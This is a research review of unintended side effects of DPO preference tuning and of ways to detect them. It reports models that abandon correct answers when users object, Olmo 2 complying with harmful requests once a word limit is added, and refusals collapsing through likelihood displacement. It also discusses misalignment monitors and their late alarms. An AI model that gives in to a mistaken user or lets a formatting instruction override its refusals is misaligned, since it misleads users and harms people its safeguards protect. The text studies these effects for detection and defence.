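Shi and colleagues scored the answers with word-level F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. Extra words lower the score. If the reference answer has two words and the model includes both in a ten-word sentence, the sentence scores 0.33. DPO often makes answers longer, so a lower F1 might reflect wordiness instead of forgetting. To check, they also had GPT-4o grade the answers. Its scores were higher, but the trend was similar.

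They plot this trend but don't report a correlation. Heavier training could also lower the chosen log-probability and damage recall independently, and they did not test whether the log-probability falls first.

### Mathematics

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report some of the clearest losses in mathematical ability in *SimPO*. They trained four models with nine preference-tuning methods and ran six standard benchmarks on each. The table shows the results for DPO. The two "Base" models had first gone through SFT on a public chat dataset.

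| Starting model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Six-test average before | Six-test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 65.5 | 65.9 |

Llama-3-Instruct's score on school math fell by 19 points, but its average benchmark score fell by only one, mainly because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by seven. For the two Base models, the average rose while math got worse. The decline wasn't visible in chat quality either, as Mistral-Base's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.4% to 15.1%.

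The results for the other methods suggest that GSM8K scores may fall because the loss lacks a likelihood term for the chosen answer. Four of the nine losses (RRHF, SLiC, CPO and ORPO) include one. On Llama-3-Instruct, these four lowered GSM8K scores by 1 to 4 points, while the other five lowered them by 10 to 25. Llama-3-Base shows the same split. The Mistral results are less consistent. RRHF cut Mistral-Base's score to 4.8 despite its likelihood term, while KTO raised it by ten points without one.

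Meng and colleagues suggest that math performance drops when correct text becomes less likely, and the Llama results fit that idea. In a math pair, changing one token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But Meng and colleagues also list the training data, the training settings and mismatched chat templates as possible causes, and they don't report log-probabilities alongside the math scores.

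Newer results are milder. *LSC-DPO* (2026) ran the same six tests on Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, and found that its variant of DPO caused no consistent loss compared with SFT. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran the MMLU exam on the released checkpoints of two open pipelines. Tülu 3 8B scored 57.6% after SFT and 57.5% after DPO, and Olmo 3 7B went from 56.3% to 57.5%. These MMLU scores don't rule out a loss in mathematics, because in the 2024 runs Llama-3-Instruct's MMLU score moved by only 0.2 points while its math score collapsed.

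Some apparent changes in skill are changes in answer format. After SFT, 1.9% of Olmo 3's MMLU answers contained no readable letter, compared with 0.3% after DPO. If the model would have answered those questions about as well as the rest, the drop in unreadable answers explains around three quarters of its gain. One deliberately bad run, in which the weaker model wrote the chosen answers, scored 27.9%, but 43% of its answers had no readable letter, and 49% of the readable ones were correct. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar failures after DPO, in which models wrote out the text of an option instead of selecting it, or replied that they didn't know.

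### A thirty-point loss with a flat chosen reward

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tracked three skills through the same eight runs. Each run trained Qwen3.5-4B for 180 steps on preference pairs about company filings, using a per-token form of DPO with a likelihood term. The model then had to copy three fields from a passage, write a tool call, and sort questions into five categories by writing a label. Each task had 160 test items, and the table shows averages over the eight runs.

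| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer's log-probability (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fields | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting questions | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The chosen answers' average log-probability stayed within 0.08 nats per token of its starting value at every checkpoint. The margin ended at 7.1 on the training pairs and 7.0 on held-out pairs, which would normally be evidence that the model was learning something general. Neither measure revealed the 30-point drop in sorting.

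After 20 steps, sorting accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points, but nearly every output was still one of the five valid labels, so a check on format alone would have missed the drop. By about step 90, a fifth of the outputs were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share later halved, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept growing. Training began at the full learning rate with no warm-up, which may explain part of the early drop.

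The log-probability of correct answers fell most on the task whose performance dropped most. A developer can measure this log-probability with teacher forcing on any test that has reference answers, and it is a more specific signal than the log-probability of the preference pairs. But it predicts the size of the damage poorly. On tool calls, it fell by 1.04 nats per token, while accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

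A fall of 1.04 nats cuts a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.32. The model may still choose that token if no other has a higher probability, but a slightly larger fall could change the answer. The gap between the correct token and the most likely alternative might therefore give a better warning. Yuan did not measure this gap, and the comparison of log-probabilities used too few checkpoints to show whether they fell before accuracy did.

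The eight runs differed only in their random seed, but their final sorting accuracy ranged from 49% to 77%. One good run is therefore weak evidence that another run with the same settings will be safe.

### Giving in to a mistaken user

Sycophantic agreement is a loss of honesty in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Blank and colleagues measured it on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user replied with one of 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. Their sycophancy rate is the share of these exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

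For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. The model's MMLU score improved at both steps. DPO doesn't always raise the rate, since Tülu 3's fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

To find out what caused the rise, they retrained Olmo 3's SFT model in several ways.

| Further training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
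| DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on pairs from one strong and one weak Qwen model | 38.1% |
| The same, with chosen and rejected answers swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on pairs selected by a GPT judge from many models' answers | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| Six other preference losses | 32.4% to 44.5% |

Swapping the labels nearly eliminated the behavior, so the contrast between the two Qwen models' answers must cause much of the rise. The swap also cut the MMLU score to 39%, so it isn't a remedy. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, and switching to another preference loss didn't help.

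The rate also grew with the amount of data. With randomly selected pairs from the two Qwen models, it was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability, rose along a similar curve, so a developer watching it would have seen what looked like successful learning. In a pilot run on 10,000 pairs, the rate would have risen by less than two points.

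The wording of the challenge matters too. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so a developer who used only those challenges would have concluded that DPO had no effect.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

Likewise, a safeguard may weaken only under conditions that a standard test leaves out. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared Olmo 2 7B before and after DPO on 120 harmful requests from a public collection of real chats. Each request came with a distractor, meaning an instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit. The team sampled 100 answers per prompt and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer was harmful.

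After DPO, the model gave harmful answers much more often, but only when the distractor was present. In one example, both checkpoints always refused a plain request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the user added a 50-word limit, the SFT model still always refused, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time. The increase also appeared with more natural prompts and was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Both checkpoints would have passed a test made up of plain harmful requests.

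The starting model can also affect whether behavior improves or worsens. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on scenarios in which an AI system could deceive people or seek power. SFT followed by DPO reduced bad choices in the models that made them most often, but slightly increased them in a model whose pretraining data included many stories of well-behaved AI systems. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to safety data that covered misuse, such as toxic requests, more than deception or power-seeking. They report only the combined effect of the two stages, so DPO may not be responsible.

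### Did any training metric predict these losses?

A high learning rate is a plausible cause of lost skills because it changes the model faster, but there is little direct evidence. The tool-calling agent that lost its banking skill lost it after 50 extra steps at the same learning rate. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B at three learning rates spanning a factor of 20. The model's average score on three logic questions was negative at every rate, meaning it tended to give the wrong answers higher probability. Because the model failed at all three rates, the results can't show which learning rate destroys the skill.

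Pollanen also trained this model with 13 values of β. Runs that ended with wider margins had lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91, but for Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27. The test had only three questions and the results for the two models were very different, so a wide margin is not a dependable warning sign. The correlations also compare finished runs, so they don't show whether the margin gives early warning during a run.

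There is even less evidence on KL divergence. Yuan measured it only on the copying task, where it reached 0.08 nats per token and accuracy didn't fall. Meng and colleagues found that a lower β increased KL divergence and improved one model's chat scores, but they didn't report math scores for each β. Neither study compared KL divergence with the loss of a skill.

Goodfire found an internal signal for the weakened Olmo 2 safeguard, but only after discovering the behavior. The team took 150 prompts on which the DPO model complied and the SFT model refused. They fed both models' answers to the SFT model and averaged the difference in its internal activations. Adding the resulting vector to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, again mainly when a distractor was present. A developer who already has this vector could look for the same change in later runs, but Goodfire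 did not test it as an early warning.

The log-probability of correct text is therefore a known internal correlate of factual recall, performance on Yuan's sorting task, and the refusals that Razin and colleagues saw disappear through likelihood displacement. The evidence for this correlation in mathematics is indirect. Researchers have found the rise in sycophantic agreement and the distractor effect only by testing for them.

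### Comparing checkpoints item by item

Most of these losses appear only in tests, and an average score can hide a large one. Comparing results on the same items before and after training will reveal it. Each item falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, newly right (a gain) or newly wrong (a loss). The table shows a hypothetical test with 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Before | After | Gains | Losses |
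|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (200) | 60.0% | 42.5% | 5 | 40 |
| All others (800) | 72.5% | 78.8% | 70 | 20 |
| Total (1,000) | 70.0% | 71.5% | 75 | 60 |

The total has improved, but the model now fails 40 of the 120 arithmetic questions it had right, and has gained only 5 others. If training had no real effect, gains and losses would be about equally common, so a simple test for a loss is

$$z = \frac{\text{losses} - \text{gains}}{\sqrt{\text{losses} + \text{gains}}}$$

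Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2 or below −2. For arithmetic, z is 35/√45 = 5.2. For the whole test, z is −15/√135 = −1.3, so the apparent improvement could be luck.

The best run of Tang's tool-calling agent improved on 12 airline tasks and got worse on 7. In retail, it improved on 28 and got worse on 18. The same calculation gives −1.1 for airline and −1.5 for retail, so chance could explain either gain.

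Developers should group items by skill before looking at the results, and the groups may need to be small. In Pollanen's Mistral run with β at 0.01, the average logic score was +0.04, but the three questions scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. With many groups, some will show a loss by chance. Among 40 groups, a threshold of 2 would flag about two even if nothing had changed. Testing the same skill with new questions can show whether the loss is real.

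Reading the changed items before accepting the count can reveal differences in format that were scored as errors. Midway through Yuan's runs, accuracy on the copying task appeared to fall to 62%. The model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% when either form was accepted. Such a change can still matter in some applications, since a program that expects "Item 1" would fail.

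Reading the items can also identify the fault. Yuan counted 45 losses on tool calls over the eight runs, and in 35 of them the model called the right tool with the wrong company's stock symbol. Five of the 160 items accounted for 28 of the losses. There were no gains, but the SFT model had got only two items wrong, so few gains were possible.

A skill may have declined even if a test finds no statistically significant loss, because the test may be too small to detect the decline. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which sets the largest acceptable change in advance, here five points. A skill counts as preserved only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. Field copying passed, but tool calling narrowly failed because one of the two intervals Yuan calculated ran from −5.3 to −2.0 points.

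This standard needs a fairly large test. If a tenth of the items change in either direction, the interval for a single run extends about 4.1 points each way with 160 items and 1.6 points with 1,000. With 160 items, the skill would pass only if the measured change were under one point.

One answer per prompt is often too few to test safeguards. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, a single sample will miss it 95% of the time, while 100 samples will almost certainly include at least one harmful answer. The developer can compare each prompt's compliance rate between the two checkpoints, using the same sampling settings for both.

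All of this works only for behaviors someone has thought to test. Goodfire also tried a broader search, using random prompts from real chats. For each prompt, the team computed the difference in activations between the two checkpoints' answers, then grouped prompts with similar differences. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or wordier greetings, but two contained harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had accepted. Goodfire doesn't claim that this search alone would have identified the distractor effect.

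## Can the preference data warn before training starts?

Checking preference data before training starts can reveal some problems but miss others. Researchers have used the data to find pairs that make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and to predict which concepts will appear more often in a model's answers after DPO. Similar searches found almost no sign in the data of what made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

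### Pairs that look too similar to the model

Razin and colleagues, who named likelihood displacement, also devised a score that predicts which pairs will cause it. It uses the model's final hidden states. Let H_c be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

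A higher score means a greater risk that the chosen answer will become less likely. If H_c is (2, 0) and H_r is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If H_r is (1, 3) instead, the score is 2 − 4 = −2, so the first pair is riskier. The formula resembles the one for gradient entanglement, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. Using hidden states makes the score much easier to compute, because one forward pass over the dataset is enough.

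To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model they tried, the chosen log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the falls. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to risk in ordinary chat data, even though it mattered in the controlled sentiment test.

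The score also depends on answer length. The hidden states of different answers nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. A developer who removed the highest-scoring pairs would mostly keep pairs with longer chosen answers, which could make the model more verbose. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered with a length-normalized version of the score.

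### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

They applied this filter in an experiment meant to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every training prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the chosen answer. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals.

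| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. As with "No" and "Never", training lowered the probability of one refusal to favor another, and harmful answers became more likely.

When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusals increased instead. Refusals also increased when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but fell again when they kept more. Adding a likelihood term to the loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

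Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low CHES scores. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. A developer with a good refusal classifier could therefore probably get much of the benefit by removing pairs whose answers have the same label, without calculating CHES scores. A general chat dataset has no such label, and discarding 85% of its pairs would be a large loss.

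### Predicting behavior from concepts in the data

CHES identifies risky pairs but doesn't show what the model will learn from them. For that, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a method that their company, Goodfire, calls predictive data debugging. They started with Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and with Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. The method has four steps:

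1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the model's activations, breaks them into features. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as refusal or a type of formatting.
2. A program records which features are active in each prompt. It also subtracts each feature's activity in the rejected answer from its activity in the chosen one.
3. The program groups features that tend to occur in the same prompts. It separately groups features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences vary together.
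4. For each group of prompt features, it takes the pairs that express the group most strongly and compares their average difference with the average in all other pairs. The result is the predicted shift.

Suppose that on requests for illicit fiction, compliance features are 0.30 units more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, while on all other prompts the gap is 0.05. The predicted shift towards compliance on requests for illicit fiction is the difference between the two gaps, 0.25. Subtracting the second gap removes effects found across the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer.

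A second version instead groups pairs by the concepts that occur in either answer, then checks whether each concept is more common in the chosen answers. It keeps a prediction only if it has the same direction in both halves of the data.

To test both versions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared how the SFT and DPO models answered prompts from Dolci. The answer-based predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured feature changes (R² = 0.9), while the prompt-based predictions accounted for only 58% (R² = 0.58). Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a general audience, reports only the higher figure. The lower figure matters more to a developer looking for rare failures, because a prompt group often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

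This test used the same dataset and the same kind of features for the predictions and the measurements. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the method would predict behavior on very different prompts or detect changes that the autoencoder's features don't capture.

### What the method found in Dolci

The answer-based version found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. On safety benchmarks, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters all refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than after SFT, as predicted. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

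The prompt-based version found narrower problems. After DPO, the model gave more links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. It praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and it became better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from. It also agreed to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Olmo and Dolci, points out that researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody had thought to test for this kind of fan fiction.

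Reading the data cannot easily replace this kind of analysis. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of datasets built to have unexpected ones. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and frontier language models did better than the researchers.

### Fixing what the data would teach

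Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. Data filtering removes the pairs or tokens that express it. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, much as R-DPO corrects for length. Activation steering adds the concept to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but the developer adds an instruction to produce the behavior during training and removes it afterwards.

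They first planted known faults in the data. In one test, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four methods substantially reduced these mentions.

Faults that were already in the data proved harder to fix. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made the four models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, while keeping much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks. The best method reduced the invented links, physics flattery, benchmark recognition and odd fan fiction on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Goodfire is building these tools into a commercial product, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

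### Predicting changes in values

Sun, Conmy and Engels, a separate team, made a similar prediction for Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They represented each value as a direction in the model's activations and took its dot product with the difference in activation between the chosen and rejected answers. A positive result means the pair favors the value. The predicted changes, computed without any training, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes during DPO. Safety-related values had strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO, in line with the benchmark results above.

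The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from a weaker tendency to refuse. If a model expresses ten values mainly by refusing certain requests, a fall in refusals weakens all ten, and a method that detects only that fall appears to make ten correct predictions. A rank correlation also measures only the order of the changes, so it can't show whether they will be large enough to matter.

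Comparing the chosen and rejected answers also doesn't show how the model would respond by itself. If both answers are less safe than the model's own, training it to prefer the safer of the two could still make it less safe.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict from a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset whether training on it would make a model broadly misaligned. Filtering the data using these predictions often helped on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the filtering improved the model's open-ended answers.

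### A rise in sycophancy that the pairs did not reveal

The most important counterexample is the rise in sycophantic agreement that Blank and colleagues traced to Olmo 3's DPO stage. They searched Dolci for the cause in several ways. Only 4% of the pairs contained a multi-turn conversation. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, none of which showed a model abandoning a correct answer.

A language model then judged how far each answer agreed with the user's position. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. From these figures, one would have expected DPO to make the model slightly less sycophantic.

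Searches based on the model's internals also failed. Goodfire's probe-based data attribution ranks pairs by how closely the difference between their answers matches a known change in the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs eliminated 63% of the harmful compliance triggered by formatting instructions. But when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs to reduce sycophancy, it had little effect.

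Another method, logit-linear selection, selects pairs in which an instruction to be sycophantic raises the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 pairs produced a sycophancy rate less than three percentage points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the search with a new probe, a direction in the SFT model's activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies. A language-model judge flagged less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced sycophancy by a statistically significant but small amount. The words that activated the probe most strongly looked no different from those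 that activated random directions.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. A model needed at least 75,000 pairs to become as sycophantic as Olmo 3, so a developer could remove more than 70% of Dolci without lowering the rate of sycophancy. If, for example, the signal's effect in each pair is a hundredth of the size of the random variation between pairs, it won't be noticeable in any single pair. But averaging over 100,000 pairs shrinks the random variation by a factor of about 316, which makes the signal about three times as large as the remaining noise.

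Averaging helps only if the developer measures the right thing, and the average agreement score pointed slightly the wrong way. A test of the models that wrote the answers worked much better. Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the corresponding rejected ones. Blank and colleagues ran DPO with 15 different combinations of answer-writing models and compared each trained model's sycophancy rate with

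$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Here s_C is the rate for the model that wrote the chosen answers, and s_R is the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones. The formula gives 3.1 for the two Qwen models, and its value explained 76% of the variation between the trained models. A developer can calculate it before training, but only for a behavior they already suspect.

Hidden traits in preference data aren't always hard to find. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in an older dataset, chosen to make a model sycophantic or misaligned. The pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but an automated search for a prompt that would explain them found prompts describing it. In this case, the selection had concentrated the signal in a small dataset.

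How much Olmo 3's sycophancy rose depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three other sycophancy benchmarks on Olmo 3 7B and found that DPO raised the model's scores by only two to four points. The scores were already between 60% and 84% after SFT. One benchmark uses increasingly forceful objections, the last of which cites a source. The other two measure agreement with the user's opinions and how far the model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The large rise that Blank and colleagues measured therefore doesn't mean DPO made the model much more sycophantic in general.

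During DPO, Fel and colleagues kept sycophancy close to the SFT level by penalizing the margin for depending on the probe's sycophancy direction. The penalty preserved DPO's benchmark gains and worked in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate. The penalty, like the test of the answer-writing models, requires the developer to know which behavior to prevent.

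### Amplifying the effect of a short trial

If the data don't give a clear answer, a developer can train for a small part of the planned run and exaggerate the change. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, does this by combining the logits of the models before and after the trial:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

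The program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and runs both models again for the next token. Suppose a model's odds of complying with a harmful request are 1 to 10,000, and a short trial raises the compliant token's logit by 0.3 relative to the refusing one. The odds become about 1 to 7,400, a change that ordinary sampling would miss. With α at 20, the logit rises by 21 × 0.3 = 6.3, and the model complies about once in 19 attempts.

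Goodfire tested this on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning, using one harmful request.

| Share of the run completed | Sampling | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | normal | none in 50,000 |
| 5% | normal | none in 50,000 |
| 5% | amplified | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | normal | 1 in 300 |
| 100% | normal | 1 in 100 |

The amplified model showed the problem after a twentieth of the training. The method also worked on a model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated prompt, harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

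None of Goodfire's case studies used DPO. The method also can't show how common a behavior will be, because it exaggerates behaviors by design. Some amplified behaviors might never appear in the finished model, and setting α too high makes the text incoherent. Sycophancy in Olmo 3 would be a good test, since Blank and colleagues found that small amounts of the data could not induce it.

### Cost, model internals and prior knowledge

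The methods differ in how much work they take and how much the developer has to know in advance.

| Method | Main cost | Model internals needed | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHES | one forward pass over the pairs | hidden states | nothing, but it doesn't predict a behavior |
| Predictive data debugging | an autoencoder, a pass over the pairs, and time to read the groups | activations | nothing |
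| Value prediction | a pass over the pairs and a direction for each value | activations | a list of values |
| Testing the answer-writing models | generated answers from each of them | none | the behavior |
| Amplified short trial | part of a training run, then sampling from two models | logits only | prompts that might trigger a problem |

A developer who runs DPO on their own hardware has the weights, so they can use methods that need model internals, though this takes engineering time. With a hosted fine-tuning service, only the test of the answer-writing models may be possible, and it requires a record of which model wrote each answer. Predictive data debugging requires the least prior knowledge but the most setup, and someone has to recognize a harmful group among many harmless ones.

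## How early and how reliable are the warnings?

Nobody has yet shown that any of the signals described so far gives early warning in an offline preference-tuning run when the threshold is fixed in advance. The best-tested alarm comes from online reinforcement learning, where it went off 13 to 73 steps before each of three collapses.

### Association, detection and warning

Researchers often call a signal an early warning when their evidence supports only a weaker claim. A signal is associated with damage if runs with unusual readings tend to produce worse models. It detects damage if it changes within a run at about the time the answers get worse. It is an early warning only if it changes while the answers are still good. Readings from the ends of 17 runs can establish an association, but they can't show when the signal changed.

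| Signal | Strongest claim supported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairwise accuracy | association, often in the wrong direction | a reading that separates good runs from bad |
| Probability kept on the starting model's top ten tokens | association | readings during a run |
| Chosen log-probability | association, varying by task | evidence on timing |
| KL divergence | association | a test of one run's limit on later runs |
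| Probability of the end-of-text token | association | readings during a run |
| Log-probability of correct test answers | association | enough checkpoints to show the order of events |
| Reversal in entropy | detection | a tested threshold |
| Length of generated answers | detection | a lead over the fall in quality |
| Common-mode offset | warning, in hindsight | an alarm tested on new runs |

The offset gives the earliest warning, up to 1,200 steps ahead, but Li and colleagues measured it from completed runs. Unlike the other signals, checks on the preference data always come before the damage, so an association with damage across runs is enough for them to serve as warnings, provided it holds for new datasets.

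In an offline run, detecting degeneration after it starts is nearly as useful as warning of it in advance. A developer who saves checkpoints can go back to an earlier one, so an alarm that comes 100 steps late wastes only those 100 steps of computation. Advance warning matters more when the damage is hard to undo, for instance when a deployed model is halfway through answering a user.

### Measuring alarms against the onset

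*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to test warnings in that second situation. The paper studies alarms within single answers rather than over a training run, but the method would work for either.

Testing whether a warning comes early requires marking the onset, the token at which the failure begins. The developer uses one set of answers to set the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of healthy answers, such as 5%, trigger an alarm. The developer then runs the monitor on new answers with the same threshold and counts how often the first alarm comes before the onset. This count is compared with the count for random alarms set to the same false-alarm rate.

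That comparison is necessary because even a useless alarm is often early. Suppose a 2,000-step training run starts to degenerate at step 1,500. An alarm at a random step comes before the onset 75% of the time, and when it does, its average lead is 750 steps.

De Negri and colleagues tested the method on repetition loops in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, and people checked where the loops began in the test answers. The table gives the share of first alarms that came before the loop began, counting only looping answers that triggered an alarm.

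| Monitor | Apertus | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Low entropy over recent tokens | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Repetition in recent text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Linear probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |

Of these monitors, only the linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, beat random alarms by a wide margin, and it did so on only two of the models. On prompts from new sources, its share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The entropy alarm typically fired 500 to 1,000 tokens after the loop started, because a model becomes confident about its next token only once it is repeating itself.

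AUROC, the usual score for monitors, does not measure how early a warning comes. It is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failing answer above a randomly chosen healthy one. A rule that fires only when an answer reaches the token limit scored about 0.999 on all three models, although it can never give advance warning. Medicine has the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm, scored 0.87 over all its predictions. On predictions made before clinicians had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

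*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares the timing of alarms with the onset of emergent misalignment over whole training runs, though in SFT rather than preference tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. The onset was the first checkpoint at which the measured rate of misalignment crossed 6%, and the alarm was the first checkpoint at which a predictive model put that rate above 6%. In the 24 runs with both an onset and an alarm, the alarm came before the onset in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero, so the monitor typically gave no advance warning.

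### Lead times from online reinforcement learning

Researchers have measured only a few lead times over whole runs of preference-like training, all in online reinforcement learning. These lead times don't transfer directly to DPO, because the signals are based on answers or actions that the policy generates as it trains.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes four runs of a search agent in which the number of search-and-read turns per task became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the normal number of turns, but calls this a rule of thumb calibrated on the same runs. According to the summary of those runs, one ran out of memory around step 213 and another learned nothing, so it is unclear how many of the four contained a clean collapse to predict.

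Mei and colleagues found a longer lead time in their multi-round experiment, in which each model wrote the scoring criteria for the next round. They measured polarization, the share of answers scoring 0 or at least 0.99 out of 1. The table shows the results for their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Round | Polarization | Final KL divergence | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.310 | 50.8 |
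| 2 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.066 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.055 | training collapsed |

Polarization jumped 3.6-fold in round 3, one round before the task score collapsed. The KL divergence, which restarted with each round's new reference model, kept falling.

Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when polarization exceeds both 0.15 and twice its previous value. They say this rule also works on their 14-billion-parameter model, but their own figures don't support that. Polarization in that model rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, which is well below 0.15. The task score started to decline in the same round, so the rise could at best have shown that the decline had begun.

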